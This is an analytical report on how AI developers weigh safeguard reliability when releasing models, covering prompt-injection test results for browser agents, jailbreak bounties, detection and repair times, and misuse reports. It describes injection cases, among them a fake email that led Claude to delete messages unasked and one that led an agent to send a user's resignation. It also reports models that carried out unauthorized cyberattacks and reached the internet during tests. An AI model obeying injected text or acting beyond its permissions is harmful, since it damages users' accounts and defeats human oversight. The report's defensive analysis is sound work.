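In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organizations because it was so much better than earlier models at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic wanted defenders to repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for a wider release, yet released a public version of a Mythos-class model less than three months later.

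Restricted access had widened even before that. Herrera and Nolan report that Anthropic began with 12 partners and added about 40 US software companies. It then gave the government a list of 111 more organizations, many of them abroad. The government approved the list, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. If these groups don't overlap, more than 200 organizations had access or were due to get it within about two months. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. Contractors who were not on any list also had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks.

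The quick move to a public version could mean that Anthropic's safeguards improved or that it lowered its standard under commercial pressure. The low success rate of its automated attacker against Fable 5 suggests that the safeguards improved. But to rule out a lower standard, outsiders would have to compare the June results with a requirement Anthropic had set in April.

Anthropic also has models that it hasn't released in any form. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes two successors to Mythos 5, which the company calls Model 1 and Model 2. Anthropic's staff use Model 2 heavily to write software and produce training data, and the company considers it noticeably better than Mythos 5 for many internal tasks. The article doesn't explain why Model 2 is unavailable to customers. Anthropic may have judged it too dangerous, but it could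 also be unfinished or too expensive to sell, so its existence isn't evidence that the company rejected a release on safety grounds. GPT-6.1 Astra is a better example of a company holding back a model for safety, because OpenAI said it did so to meet its safety standards.

Keeping a model from customers doesn't make it harmless. One of the Anthropic models that carried out real cyberattacks during internal tests was unreleased.

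### What is missing from the record

In all three launches, the developers strengthened safeguards because they were unsure of the model's abilities. Their doubts about the safeguards led to more false alarms and narrower access, and in Astra's case to a delay of several weeks. None of the three developers published a required level of reliability against which their decisions could be checked, though Anthropic gave a loose expectation that Fable 5's classifiers would last "several days".

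Most of the evidence also comes from the companies whose decisions it would be used to judge. The public knows about Astra's delay, the reasons for it and the final verdict almost entirely through OpenAI. Fable 5 is unusual because government officials, people familiar with Amazon and outside experts also talked to reporters. Their accounts include important facts missing from Anthropic's posts about the withdrawal, such as the dispute over who could use Mythos Preview. They also contradict one another on how much warning the company received. Other launches may have had similar complications that nobody outside the company has described.

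Internal disagreement is even harder to see. At Anthropic, specialists write up their findings about a model's risks and ask colleagues for comments. An executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer then makes the final decision. Developers seldom publish such comments, so outsiders don't know whether anyone at Anthropic objected to releasing Fable 5 before AISI had finished its tests. Outsiders also rarely learn about releases that a company rejected. A company's approval would be fairly strong evidence that a model met a demanding standard if the company turned down one model in three, but much weaker evidence if it had never turned one down.

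Mistakes in verbal risk ratings are hard to spot. For 16 days, the summary of Fable 5's system card gave the risk from misaligned behavior as "low", while the detailed section said "very low". Anthropic corrected the summary on June 25. A reader who noticed the mismatch could not have told from the evidence which rating was right, because there is no published definition of the boundary between them.

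Outside testers could fill some of these gaps, but they need the developer's permission to test a model before its release. AISI's unfinished tests gave the clearest warning about Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing them. In September 2026, however, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported, citing the Financial Times, that the company had declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release.

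The three launches are also a poor guide to the rest of the industry, because Anthropic and OpenAI made the two models that best withstood FAR.AI's attacks. It would be at least as useful to know what xAI and Google knew about their safeguards when they decided to launch the models that FAR.AI broke cheaply.

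## Agents released while prompt injection remains unsolved

AI agents that browse the web, read email or operate a computer are the clearest example of products launched with a known failure rate. When Anthropic first offered customers a browser agent in August 2025, it announced that 11.2% of test attacks still got through the new defenses.

### Why agents can't ignore what they read

An agent that answers email has to read messages from strangers, any of which can contain a prompt injection. Older software can often keep commands and data apart. A database, for instance, can treat a customer's name purely as data and never run it as a command. But a language model receives the user's request and the stranger's message as one stream of text. Developers train it to obey the request and treat the message as information, but a well-written attack can sometimes overcome this learned tendency.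 OpenAI acknowledges that the nature of the problem makes "deterministic security guarantees" difficult.

Attacks hidden in outside material are harder to stop than attacks in the user's own messages. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks delivered directly through chat, but on 3.77% of attacks hidden in content that an agent processed. An agent that refused to read untrusted text couldn't summarize an inbox, so developers can't solve the problem by blocking more content.

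A hijacked agent mostly harms the customer who switched it on and anyone whose messages or files that customer holds, whereas a biological weapon built with a chatbot's help endangers strangers. A developer can warn its customers and let them choose whether to take the risk, but it can't do that for the weapon's potential victims. Customers can weigh the risk only if they know how often attacks succeed and what a hijacked agent could do with their accounts.

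### Claude's browser agent, from pilot to general release

Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Without Anthropic's new defenses, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded. In one, a fake email from the user's employer contained instructions to delete messages for "mailbox hygiene", and Claude deleted them without asking the user. The new defenses stopped that attack and lowered the overall success rate to 11.2%.

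Anthropic limited the pilot to 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan and looked for people whose work was not sensitive or safety-critical. Before a wider release, it wanted to get attack success rates "much closer to zero". In November 2025 it opened a beta version of the agent to everyone on the Max plan, and in the summer of 2026 it made the agent generally available on every paid plan. It published test results with each announcement.

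| Date | Model | Attacks in the test | Success without added safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Pilot version | 123 test cases | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | Adaptive attacker, 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Summer 2026 | Opus 4.5 | Stronger attacks from professional red-teamers | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| Summer 2026 | Opus 5 | The same stronger attacks | 3.8% | 0% |
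| September 2026 | Fable 5.1 | Professional attacks in 110 environments, 10 attempts each | 2.64% | 0% |

Claude has become harder to hijack. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, no attack from the pilot's original test succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even without extra safeguards, so the company retired that test.

The two rows for Opus 4.5 show how much the attack success rate depends on which attacks are tested. With the best safeguards of November 2025, the model let through 1.4% of attacks in one test and 16.7% in the other. Anthropic had also changed other parts of the test, which may explain some of the gap. Anyone who judged the November release by the 1.4% figure would have badly underestimated what a skilled attacker could do. Anthropic wrote in its November post that a 1% attack success rate "still represents meaningful risk".

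In the September test, Anthropic recorded no successes in 1,100 attempts against Fable 5.1 with full safeguards, which are probes that scan incoming material for injections and a classifier that checks the agent's actions before they happen. Red-teamers had developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, so the test doesn't show how well Fable 5.1 would resist attackers who adapted to it. Even for these attacks, the true success rate may not be zero. If all 1,100 attempts were independent, the rule of three would put it below about 0.3%. But attempts in the same environment probably tend to fail together, and counting only the 110 environments raises the limit to about 2.7%.

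### Claude, GPT and Gemini under similar attacks

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied a public contest in hijacking agents. The group includes staff from Gray Swan, several AI developers and the US and British governments' testing institutes. Gray Swan counts 464 participants and more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attack counted as a success only if the agent did something harmful and also hid it from the user. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

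Gray Swan now tests newer models against about 1,800 of the best attacks from its contests. The results that Anthropic and OpenAI published in September 2026 come from these tests.

| Model | Chance of at least one success in 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |

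The Claude models ran without their safeguards against prompt injection, while OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards on, so Anthropic's lead may be larger than it looks. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models. The figures also depend on the test. In July, The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 within 15 attempts. In September, after adding nine scenarios and 670 attacks, Anthropic reported 4.8% for the same model.

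As with jailbreaks, retrying helps the attacker. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes an earlier Gray Swan test in which attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100.

Coding agents did much worse in Anthropic's hardest test. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts at each. Against Fable 5.1 with probes on, 12.8% of attempts succeeded, and the attacker got through at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic treats this as a stress test because real attackers can't usually practice on the exact system they will face.

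The same test showed that a safeguard against misuse had made the agent easier to hijack. When Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifier flags a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers it. Without the probes, the attacker succeeded in 56.87% of attempts, always through Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a hijacking. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

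Developers also disagree about whether people or automated systems find more attacks. In November 2025, Anthropic wrote that human researchers consistently outperform automated systems at discovering creative attacks. OpenAI has since reported that its automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. If that holds for other models, a model's resistance to human testers is weak evidence that it can resist automated attacks.

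Results from outside the big developers can look far worse. In *ENT-IPI Bench*, Cohen and Segal (2026) tested eight leading models as business agents in 147 attack scenarios, and every model failed in most of them. Their company, Alice, works on AI safety for other businesses and has an interest in finding problems. But an agent that another company builds on a commercial model may lack some of the safeguards in the developer's finished product, so the developer's figures may not apply to it.

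### The same 1% in two products

Suppose 100,000 people each use an agent that encounters ten prompt injections a year, and 1% of these succeed. Attackers would then hijack agents 10,000 times a year.

If the agent can only read public web pages and summarize them, a hijacking produces a misleading summary. The user might buy a worse product and lose $5 on average. The total loss is $50,000 a year, or 50 cents per user, which most people would accept for a useful tool.

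If the agent can move money from the user's bank account, and each hijacking costs $2,000, the losses total $20 million a year, or $200 per user. To reduce the annual loss to $50,000 by resisting attacks alone, the developer would need to make the attacks' success rate 400 times lower, or one in 40,000. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take about 120,000 independent attacks with no successes.

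The developer could reach the same $50,000 without improving the model. If a confirmation step stopped nine out of ten fraudulent payments and a cap limited the rest to $50 each, the 1,000 payments that got through would cost $50,000. Measures that limit the damage therefore deserve as much attention as the success rate, and a developer can verify a payment cap much more easily than a rate of one in 40,000.

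"Read-only" needs a strict definition here, because an agent that can read private email and open web pages can leak the email to an attacker by including its text in the address of a page it opens.

### Measures that limit the damage

In the 2025 pilot, Claude asked for confirmation before it published anything, made a purchase or shared personal data. OpenAI gives its agents a written policy on when to stop and ask. In simulated office work with no attacker present, this policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorized transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. Astra's fell from 6.8% to 4.3%, but its rate of data leaks hardly changed (4.3% without the policy, 4.5% with it). Perhaps a leak can happen during a step that looks too routine to ask about.

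A policy like this is part of the text the model reads, so an attacker can try to persuade the model to ignore it. The "mailbox hygiene" email claimed that no additional confirmation was required, and Claude didn't ask for any. A fixed rule in the surrounding software, such as holding every payment until the user clicks a button, doesn't depend on the model's judgment.

Anthropic has since relied less on users' approval. In the general release, a classifier compares each action with the user's request and blocks any that don't match, so the user no longer has to approve each action. Users can switch back to manual approval. There is a good case for this change, since people may stop reading approval requests after many harmless ones. But the new default also gives people fewer chances to stop an attack that every automated check has missed.

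Developers can also block agents from certain sites. During the pilot, Anthropic blocked financial services, adult content and pirated content, and advised users to avoid sites with legal or medical information. Blocking banks prevents direct access to a user's money, but an attacker could still gain access through email, which people use to reset passwords.

OpenAI's Atlas has a logged-out mode, in which the agent works without the user's account credentials. A hijacked agent then can't open the user's email, but it also can't do much of what people want an agent for. For sensitive sites, Atlas has a "Watch Mode" meant to keep the user aware and in control. Watching may help against attacks like those in the Gray Swan contest, where the agent had to conceal what it had done, so a user who read only its final report would have missed them.

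Agents pose a further risk when the user is logged in to many sites at once. A browser rule called the same-origin policy normally prevents one website from reading another's data. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) describes University of Washington tests of seven browsers with agents. In four of the browsers, an injection on one page could make the agent read data from other sites. Narrower permissions reduce this risk. Claude's users can grant or revoke access site by site, and companies can restrict the agent to approved domains.

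A staged rollout limits how many people a failure can reach. As the rollout expands, the number of victims can rise even if attacks succeed less often. If every user's agent met one attack, the pilot's 11.2% success rate would have meant 112 hijackings among 1,000 users. November's 1.4% rate would mean 14,000 at a service with a million users.

### Attacks on released agents and the developers' responses

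Researchers have repeatedly broken agents that customers were already using. In 2025, an attack on Perplexity's Comet browser instructed the agent to start password recovery for the user's Gmail account. Perplexity tried to fix the flaw but did not fully succeed, according to *Anthropic’s auto-clicking AI Chrome extension raises browser-hijacking concerns*. Fortune (2025) reported that Brave, which makes a competing browser, had disclosed a flaw in Comet and later warned that all AI browsers were vulnerable to this kind of attack.

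OpenAI launched Atlas in October 2025, and within days people showed that text hidden in a document or placed on the clipboard could manipulate its agent. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, pointed to logged-out mode, Watch Mode and systems for quickly detecting and blocking attack campaigns (Fortune, 2025).

OpenAI then trained an AI attacker by trial and error to hijack the Atlas agent. The attacker could try each injection on a simulated copy of the agent, read the agent's private reasoning and revise the attack before submitting it. It produced an email that made the agent send the user's resignation to their CEO when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply. In December, OpenAI gave all Atlas users a new version of the agent that it had trained against such attacks, and strengthened the surrounding safeguards. Its post conceded that prompt injection would probably never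 be fully solved. The post gave no success rate for attacks before or after the update, so customers could not tell how much risk remained.

Researchers continued to demonstrate attacks in 2026. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in June the security company LayerX got several AI browsers, including Atlas and Comet, to leak credentials. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents within ten days in July, and that Claude for Chrome was among the targets. In September, *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) described a different kind of attack, in which a malicious browser extension manipulates the agent. Tests that place attacks only in web pages and emails would not measure that risk.

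These attacks were demonstrations by researchers, not thefts from customers. They show that attacks on real products work, but they don't measure how often criminals use them. Anthropic says it collects attacks that succeed against its current models, including some found by monitoring real use, and uses them to train later models and safeguards.

### Whether such agents should be on sale

Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, called the pilot's 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that releasing such agents without completely reliable protection was wise. By June 2026, attackers in a public challenge had failed 6,000 times to get a secret out of an email agent running on Claude Opus 4.6. Willison (2026) agreed that the developers' training appeared to make attacks much harder, but still advised against deploying any system where an injection could cause irreversible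 damage.

The vendor Superalign similarly advises assuming that agents "will eventually follow a malicious instruction". It cites Anthropic's tests of an agent that controls a computer's screen, in which an attacker with 200 attempts got past the safeguards in 57.1% of scenarios. In the September tests, Fable 5.1 with probes failed in two of 14 scenarios. The advice still holds despite this large improvement, because a patient attacker would still sometimes succeed.

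NIST, the US standards agency, says agents face growing risks from this kind of hijacking. Particle.news' *OpenAI Says Prompt Injection Is a Lasting Threat to AI Browsers* says industry guidance favors layered defenses and limited privileges over hoping for a permanent fix. Some critics go further, as in Live Science's *AI web browsers 'aren't ready for the public,' scientists warn*.

Anthropic replies that internal tests can't reproduce the variety of sites people visit, the requests they make or the attacks they meet. It also argued in 2025 that browser agents were inevitable and that competitors were already releasing them, which made the safety work urgent. The argument that developers need to learn from real use is a good one for a small pilot with volunteers. But criminals have little reason to write attacks for 1,000 people's agents, so a pilot with few attacks is weak evidence of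 what will happen after a general release. Developers can also learn a good deal without exposing customers, as OpenAI did when its own attacker found the resignation attack internally.

Neither argument justifies giving an agent more access than its task requires. In December 2025, OpenAI advised Atlas users to avoid broad instructions such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", because wide latitude makes it easier for hidden content to influence the agent. In September 2026, it introduced "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra and that OpenAI describes as "built to handle everything". Astra resists injections much better than the models of 2025. In OpenAI's internal tests, it withstood 99.79% of hidden attacks, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an always-on agent reads more untrusted text, and one that handles everything can do more damage when an attack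 succeeds.

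## Finding failures after launch and responding to them

A developer that releases a product knowing some attacks will succeed is relying on its ability to notice those attacks and keep others from repeating them. If it can't, the same weakness keeps causing harm, and a launch that seemed reasonable at the time becomes harder to defend.

### How long a weakness stays open

Attackers can use a weakness from the moment one of them finds it until the developer fixes it:

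exposure = time to detect + time to repair

Suppose a jailbreak starts circulating on a private forum. The developer learns about it after 20 days and needs another five to fix it, so people can use it for 25 days. Halving the repair time would reduce that to 22.5 days, while halving the detection time would reduce it to 15.

Harm can grow faster than the time a jailbreak keeps working. If one person uses a jailbreak once on the first day and daily use doubles every five days, people use it about 208 times in 25 days but about 47 times in 15. Fixing it after 15 days instead of 25 cuts the exposure by 40% and prevents more than three-quarters of the misuse.

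The acceptable amount of exposure depends on how fast attackers work. Someone who needs 30 days of help with a biological weapon couldn't finish within either period. Computer crime is much quicker, so even a one-day repair can come too late. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who used Claude to go from one stolen access code to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

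Developers have sometimes been slow to detect failures even in their own tests. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not learn that its models had attacked Hugging Face until a week later. Anthropic took about three months to discover the earliest of the real attacks its models carried out during cybersecurity tests, according to a letter from Rep. Casar's office, which had questioned the company about them. By Mowshowitz's account, the models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in those tests. Misuse by customers who are trying to hide it may be even harder to find, because a developer controls its own test systems and can record everything that happens on them.

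### How developers find failures

In May 2025, Anthropic's bug bounty offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak of its classifiers against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. By February 2026, Anthropic had raised the maximum to $45,000. If a good universal jailbreak takes a skilled tester 50 hours to find, the top reward rose from $520 to $900 per hour of work. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak in biology from $25,000 to $50,000.

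Anthropic's bounty program has averaged more than 100 active participants a month since May 2025. They attack a free version of the model that Anthropic monitors, so the company can detect almost immediately when a participant finds a jailbreak. It can also learn from their attempts and train on them.

The bounty's scope is much narrower than the product's. Participants need Anthropic's approval, sign a confidentiality agreement, and may only try to get answers to eight questions about biology. If a criminal is already using a jailbreak, the program detects it only if a participant finds the same one. Fixing a different jailbreak may still help, because many of those Anthropic knows about exploit overlapping weaknesses.

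Anthropic also pays threat-intelligence vendors, companies that watch criminal forums and markets, to look for public jailbreaks, jailbreaks on sale and leaked API keys. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (June 2026) reported continuing discussion of "alleged jailbreaks" on hidden parts of the internet. Sellers can lie about what a jailbreak does, so the developer has to obtain and test it to know whether there is a problem. Anthropic also uses black-market sales to judge whether its bounty pays enough, since someone who can get more from a criminal has less reason to report a jailbreak.

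Developers continue to attack their own products after release. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, of computing time on one Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It planned to keep automated attacks running for as long as the model was in use. Anthropic aims to be better at finding jailbreaks than all its bounty participants combined.

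People outside the developer have found some important weaknesses. Amazon's researchers found the Fable 5 workaround, and AISI has found jailbreaks that Anthropic's other sources missed. These checks are valuable, but a developer can't count on a competitor or a government agency finding the next weakness before a criminal does.

### What Anthropic lost by reducing offline monitoring

Offline monitoring covers what customers do with a product, which bounties and forum searches don't. Offline classifiers can also be more accurate than real-time ones, because they can use more time and computing power. In May 2025, Anthropic thought offline monitoring might also show how often people discovered jailbreaks, but by February 2026 it had given this work a lower priority.

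This barely weakens Anthropic's original argument about public jailbreaks. When the company explained in May why it expected to notice them, it cited its bug bounty, threat intelligence and red-teaming, but not offline monitoring. Anyone can find a public jailbreak with an internet search, so reading customers' conversations does little to help detect one.

The change matters more for an attacker who finds a jailbreak and tells nobody. Developers won't find that jailbreak by searching forums, and a bounty participant may never discover the same method. Anthropic originally thought such an attacker was unlikely to keep access for long, because other people would probably discover the jailbreak soon. It also listed offline monitoring as one way to learn about a jailbreak that had got past all its other defenses.

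By February, Anthropic was relying on a different argument about private jailbreaks. Extensive red-teaming had found only a few universal jailbreaks, and most seemed to make the model's answers significantly worse. This is evidence that a useful private jailbreak is hard to find, but it doesn't show that Anthropic would notice one. With less offline monitoring, the company depends more on its classifiers being hard to break.

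Anthropic also planned to run its monitoring classifiers on the bounty participants' accounts and check whether they identified the people who had got past its defenses. Anthropic knew which participants had succeeded, so it could have calculated the share that the classifiers caught. Its February account of these safeguards doesn't include that figure, which would have helped readers judge the decision to cut back the monitoring.

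Anthropic still monitors trusted customers for misuse, and its investigators find and shut down criminal operations. OpenAI still lists offline detection among its cybersecurity safeguards for Astra. It has also given its monitoring systems more context for high-risk users, which should help them detect a harmful project that someone has split into harmless-looking requests.

### How quickly developers repair failures

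Retraining a classifier is often the quickest technical repair. Anthropic tested this by dividing about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming into an older and a newer half. Training a classifier on artificial variations of the older attacks reduced the success rate of the newer ones from 11% to 0.53%.

Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, though installing it in the product could take days. Anthropic's estimate of 1 to 10 days applies to repairs like this. Redesigns can take weeks or months.

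The test may have been easier than real repairs. Both halves of the data came from the same red-teaming project, so many of the newer attacks probably resembled the older ones. Retraining also raised the false alarm rate on one set of biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought it could probably correct this with more examples of harmless biology, but making and checking those examples would also take time.

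Repairs have taken longer than the 10 days Anthropic estimated, but it did not publish how long each one took, so outsiders can't tell whether the delays were days or months.

Training the classifier takes less than an hour, so it is unlikely to be the main cause of the delay. Testing may explain some of it, because Anthropic generally runs a special bug bounty before it deploys a significantly changed classifier. Skipping the bug bounty would make the repair faster, but the changed classifier might then be deployed with a new weakness.

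Anthropic also considers how urgent a repair is, based on whether the jailbreak is public, how well it works, what a fix would cost and how the fix would affect legitimate users. A private jailbreak that produces poor answers can therefore wait. This is sensible, but it means repair times for private jailbreaks are a poor guide to how fast Anthropic would fix a dangerous public one. The closest published case is the Fable 5 workaround. Customers got the model back with a new classifier 20 days after Amazon's CEO described the problem to officials, but Anthropic spent part of that time negotiating with the government.

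Banning an account is faster than changing a classifier, but the attacker can open another account or use someone else's. In one case from the September threat report, an attacker used a stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. To stop this, a developer has to notice that a legitimate customer's key is being misused, and canceling the key interrupts that customer's work.

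A developer can also restrict a model's riskiest abilities to fewer people, or withdraw the model. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline within hours of the government's order. Withdrawal stops new misuse even if nobody knows how to fix the weakness, but every customer loses the product, and attackers can still use the answers they already have.

OpenAI runs a rapid-response program around the clock. When someone reports a jailbreak, the company reproduces it, develops a fix and tests the model again. It also tries old jailbreaks on new models to check that earlier fixes still work. Working around the clock lets the team start sooner, but it can't respond to a jailbreak nobody has noticed. When OpenAI described the program before Astra's release, it did not set a maximum repair time, so outsiders can't judge whether it fixes jailbreaks as quickly as it intends to.

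### Why nobody can recall open weights

All of these repairs depend on the developer controlling access to the model. When people use Claude or ChatGPT, the model runs on computers that the developer or its partners control, so a new filter can apply to every user's conversations at once. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers, without the developer's filters. The developer can release a safer version, but it can't delete existing copies, ban users it doesn't know about or make people install the new version, so the failure remains for anyone who keeps the old one.

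Building safeguards into the model doesn't fully solve this problem. Anthropic removes some dangerous material from its training data, but it thinks a sophisticated attacker with the weights could plausibly undo the effect by training the model further. A developer should therefore assess how much harm a model could do without its safeguards, and it has to do this before publishing the weights because it can't reverse that decision.

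Open weights also limit what other companies can achieve by fixing their own products. According to Anthropic, Kimi K2.7 was among the models that could write the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5. Its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, has published the weights of earlier Kimi models. Blocking the technique on Fable 5 did not stop people from getting the same demonstration from another model.

### Older models with known weaknesses

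Developers often keep older models available because they are cheaper to run and customers have built software around them. Some improvements never reach these models, and attackers have had longer to study them. A developer can put a new classifier around an old model, but improving the model's own refusals requires more training. GPT-5.6 Sol refused far fewer hostile requests than Astra in OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, so an attacker with access to both could choose Sol.

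Bug bounties may also stop covering an older model while people can still use it. OpenAI's biology program had covered GPT-5.5, but after July 27, 2026, it accepted only jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. Researchers who find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 can therefore no longer earn that program's $50,000 reward by reporting it.

Anthropic justifies giving some older models weaker protection by saying they can't help attackers much. In its bioweapon-planning trials, people using Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, roughly midway between those using Opus 4 and those with only the internet. Anthropic applied the stronger ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 but not to Sonnet 4.

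This is a reasonable way to decide where strict safeguards are most needed. But Sonnet 4 did improve people's plans, and users may later find ways to make it more capable, for example by connecting it to better software. A developer that keeps selling an old model should therefore repeat its capability tests with new tools. Retiring the model would remove the risk more completely, if nobody else has the weights.

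### Misuse that developers have found

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They involved cyberattacks, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so they don't represent typical misuse.

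Some of these operations did serious damage before Anthropic stopped them. One group, which the company links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. The group used AI to rebuild its malicious software automatically whenever security products detected it.

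Another group of attackers, who Anthropic suspects belong to the ShinyHunters criminal collective, stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology company. One of them broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Attacks like these take many requests, so the safeguards had many chances to interrupt them but did not do so in time.

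Anthropic believes AI allowed individuals to carry out campaigns that would have required several skilled people a year earlier. It can see how the attackers used Claude, but it has to guess what they would have achieved without it. Some might have used another model or hired help. The damage from the campaigns Anthropic found is therefore an upper limit on the harm Claude added in them.

The public has less information about biological misuse. WDBO, a Florida news station, reported that someone had asked Claude to help make a virus more harmful. Developers' concern about such users therefore has some basis in actual use, but the request alone isn't enough to judge how close the person was to producing a weapon or how much any help from Claude would have mattered.

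Apart from one case of distillation, all the misuse in Anthropic's report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos models and notes that safeguards greatly reduce these models' ability to do harmful cyber tasks. But criminals had far more opportunity to misuse the other models, because Fable 5 was available to the public for only about two of the nine months and Mythos models went only to selected users.

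OpenAI also publishes reports on the misuse it finds. In October 2025, it wrote that since it began these reports in February 2024, it had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its rules. As with Anthropic's cases, the number depends on what investigators looked for and found.

Counts of the cases a developer catches can't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many it missed. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's classifier for new child abuse material led to 2,018 reports to NCMEC. Matches with known files led to about six times as many. New material may be rarer or just harder to recognize.

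A developer could estimate how many jailbreaks it has missed by comparing two independent searches, as biologists do to estimate the size of an animal population. Suppose a bug bounty finds 20 jailbreaks, an outside team finds 15, and five appear in both. The outside team found a quarter of the bounty's jailbreaks. If it also found a quarter of all jailbreaks, there are about 60, of which 30 are still unknown. The true number is probably higher, because both searches tend to find the easiest ones.

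### Reporting incidents to governments

California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services by set deadlines. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, deaths or injuries caused by loss of control of a model or unauthorized access to its weights, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the EU's Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for companies that sign it.

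| Rules | Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| SB 53 | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |
| EU code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| EU code | Death | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

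Under the EU code, companies must also send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses both sets of rules. It covers the models OpenAI has released and, for the risk that a model gets around oversight, some that it uses only internally.

These deadlines start when the company learns of the incident, so they don't limit how long it takes to detect one. They also don't limit how long the repair takes. A developer could discover a failure eleven months after it happened, report it the next day and meet every deadline in the table.

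Many safeguard failures probably don't have to be reported. If a researcher finds a universal jailbreak and nobody uses it to cause harm, it is unlikely to count as a critical safety incident under California law. The same is probably true of the contractor gap, since Anthropic found no clear misuse. Yet other developers could learn from such cases in time to prevent harm.

SB 53 does little to spread that information quickly. California exempts individual incident reports from its public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymized summaries only once a year, starting in 2027. Public disclosure can spread it much faster. Rep. Casar's office notes that Anthropic began reviewing its own cybersecurity tests on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.
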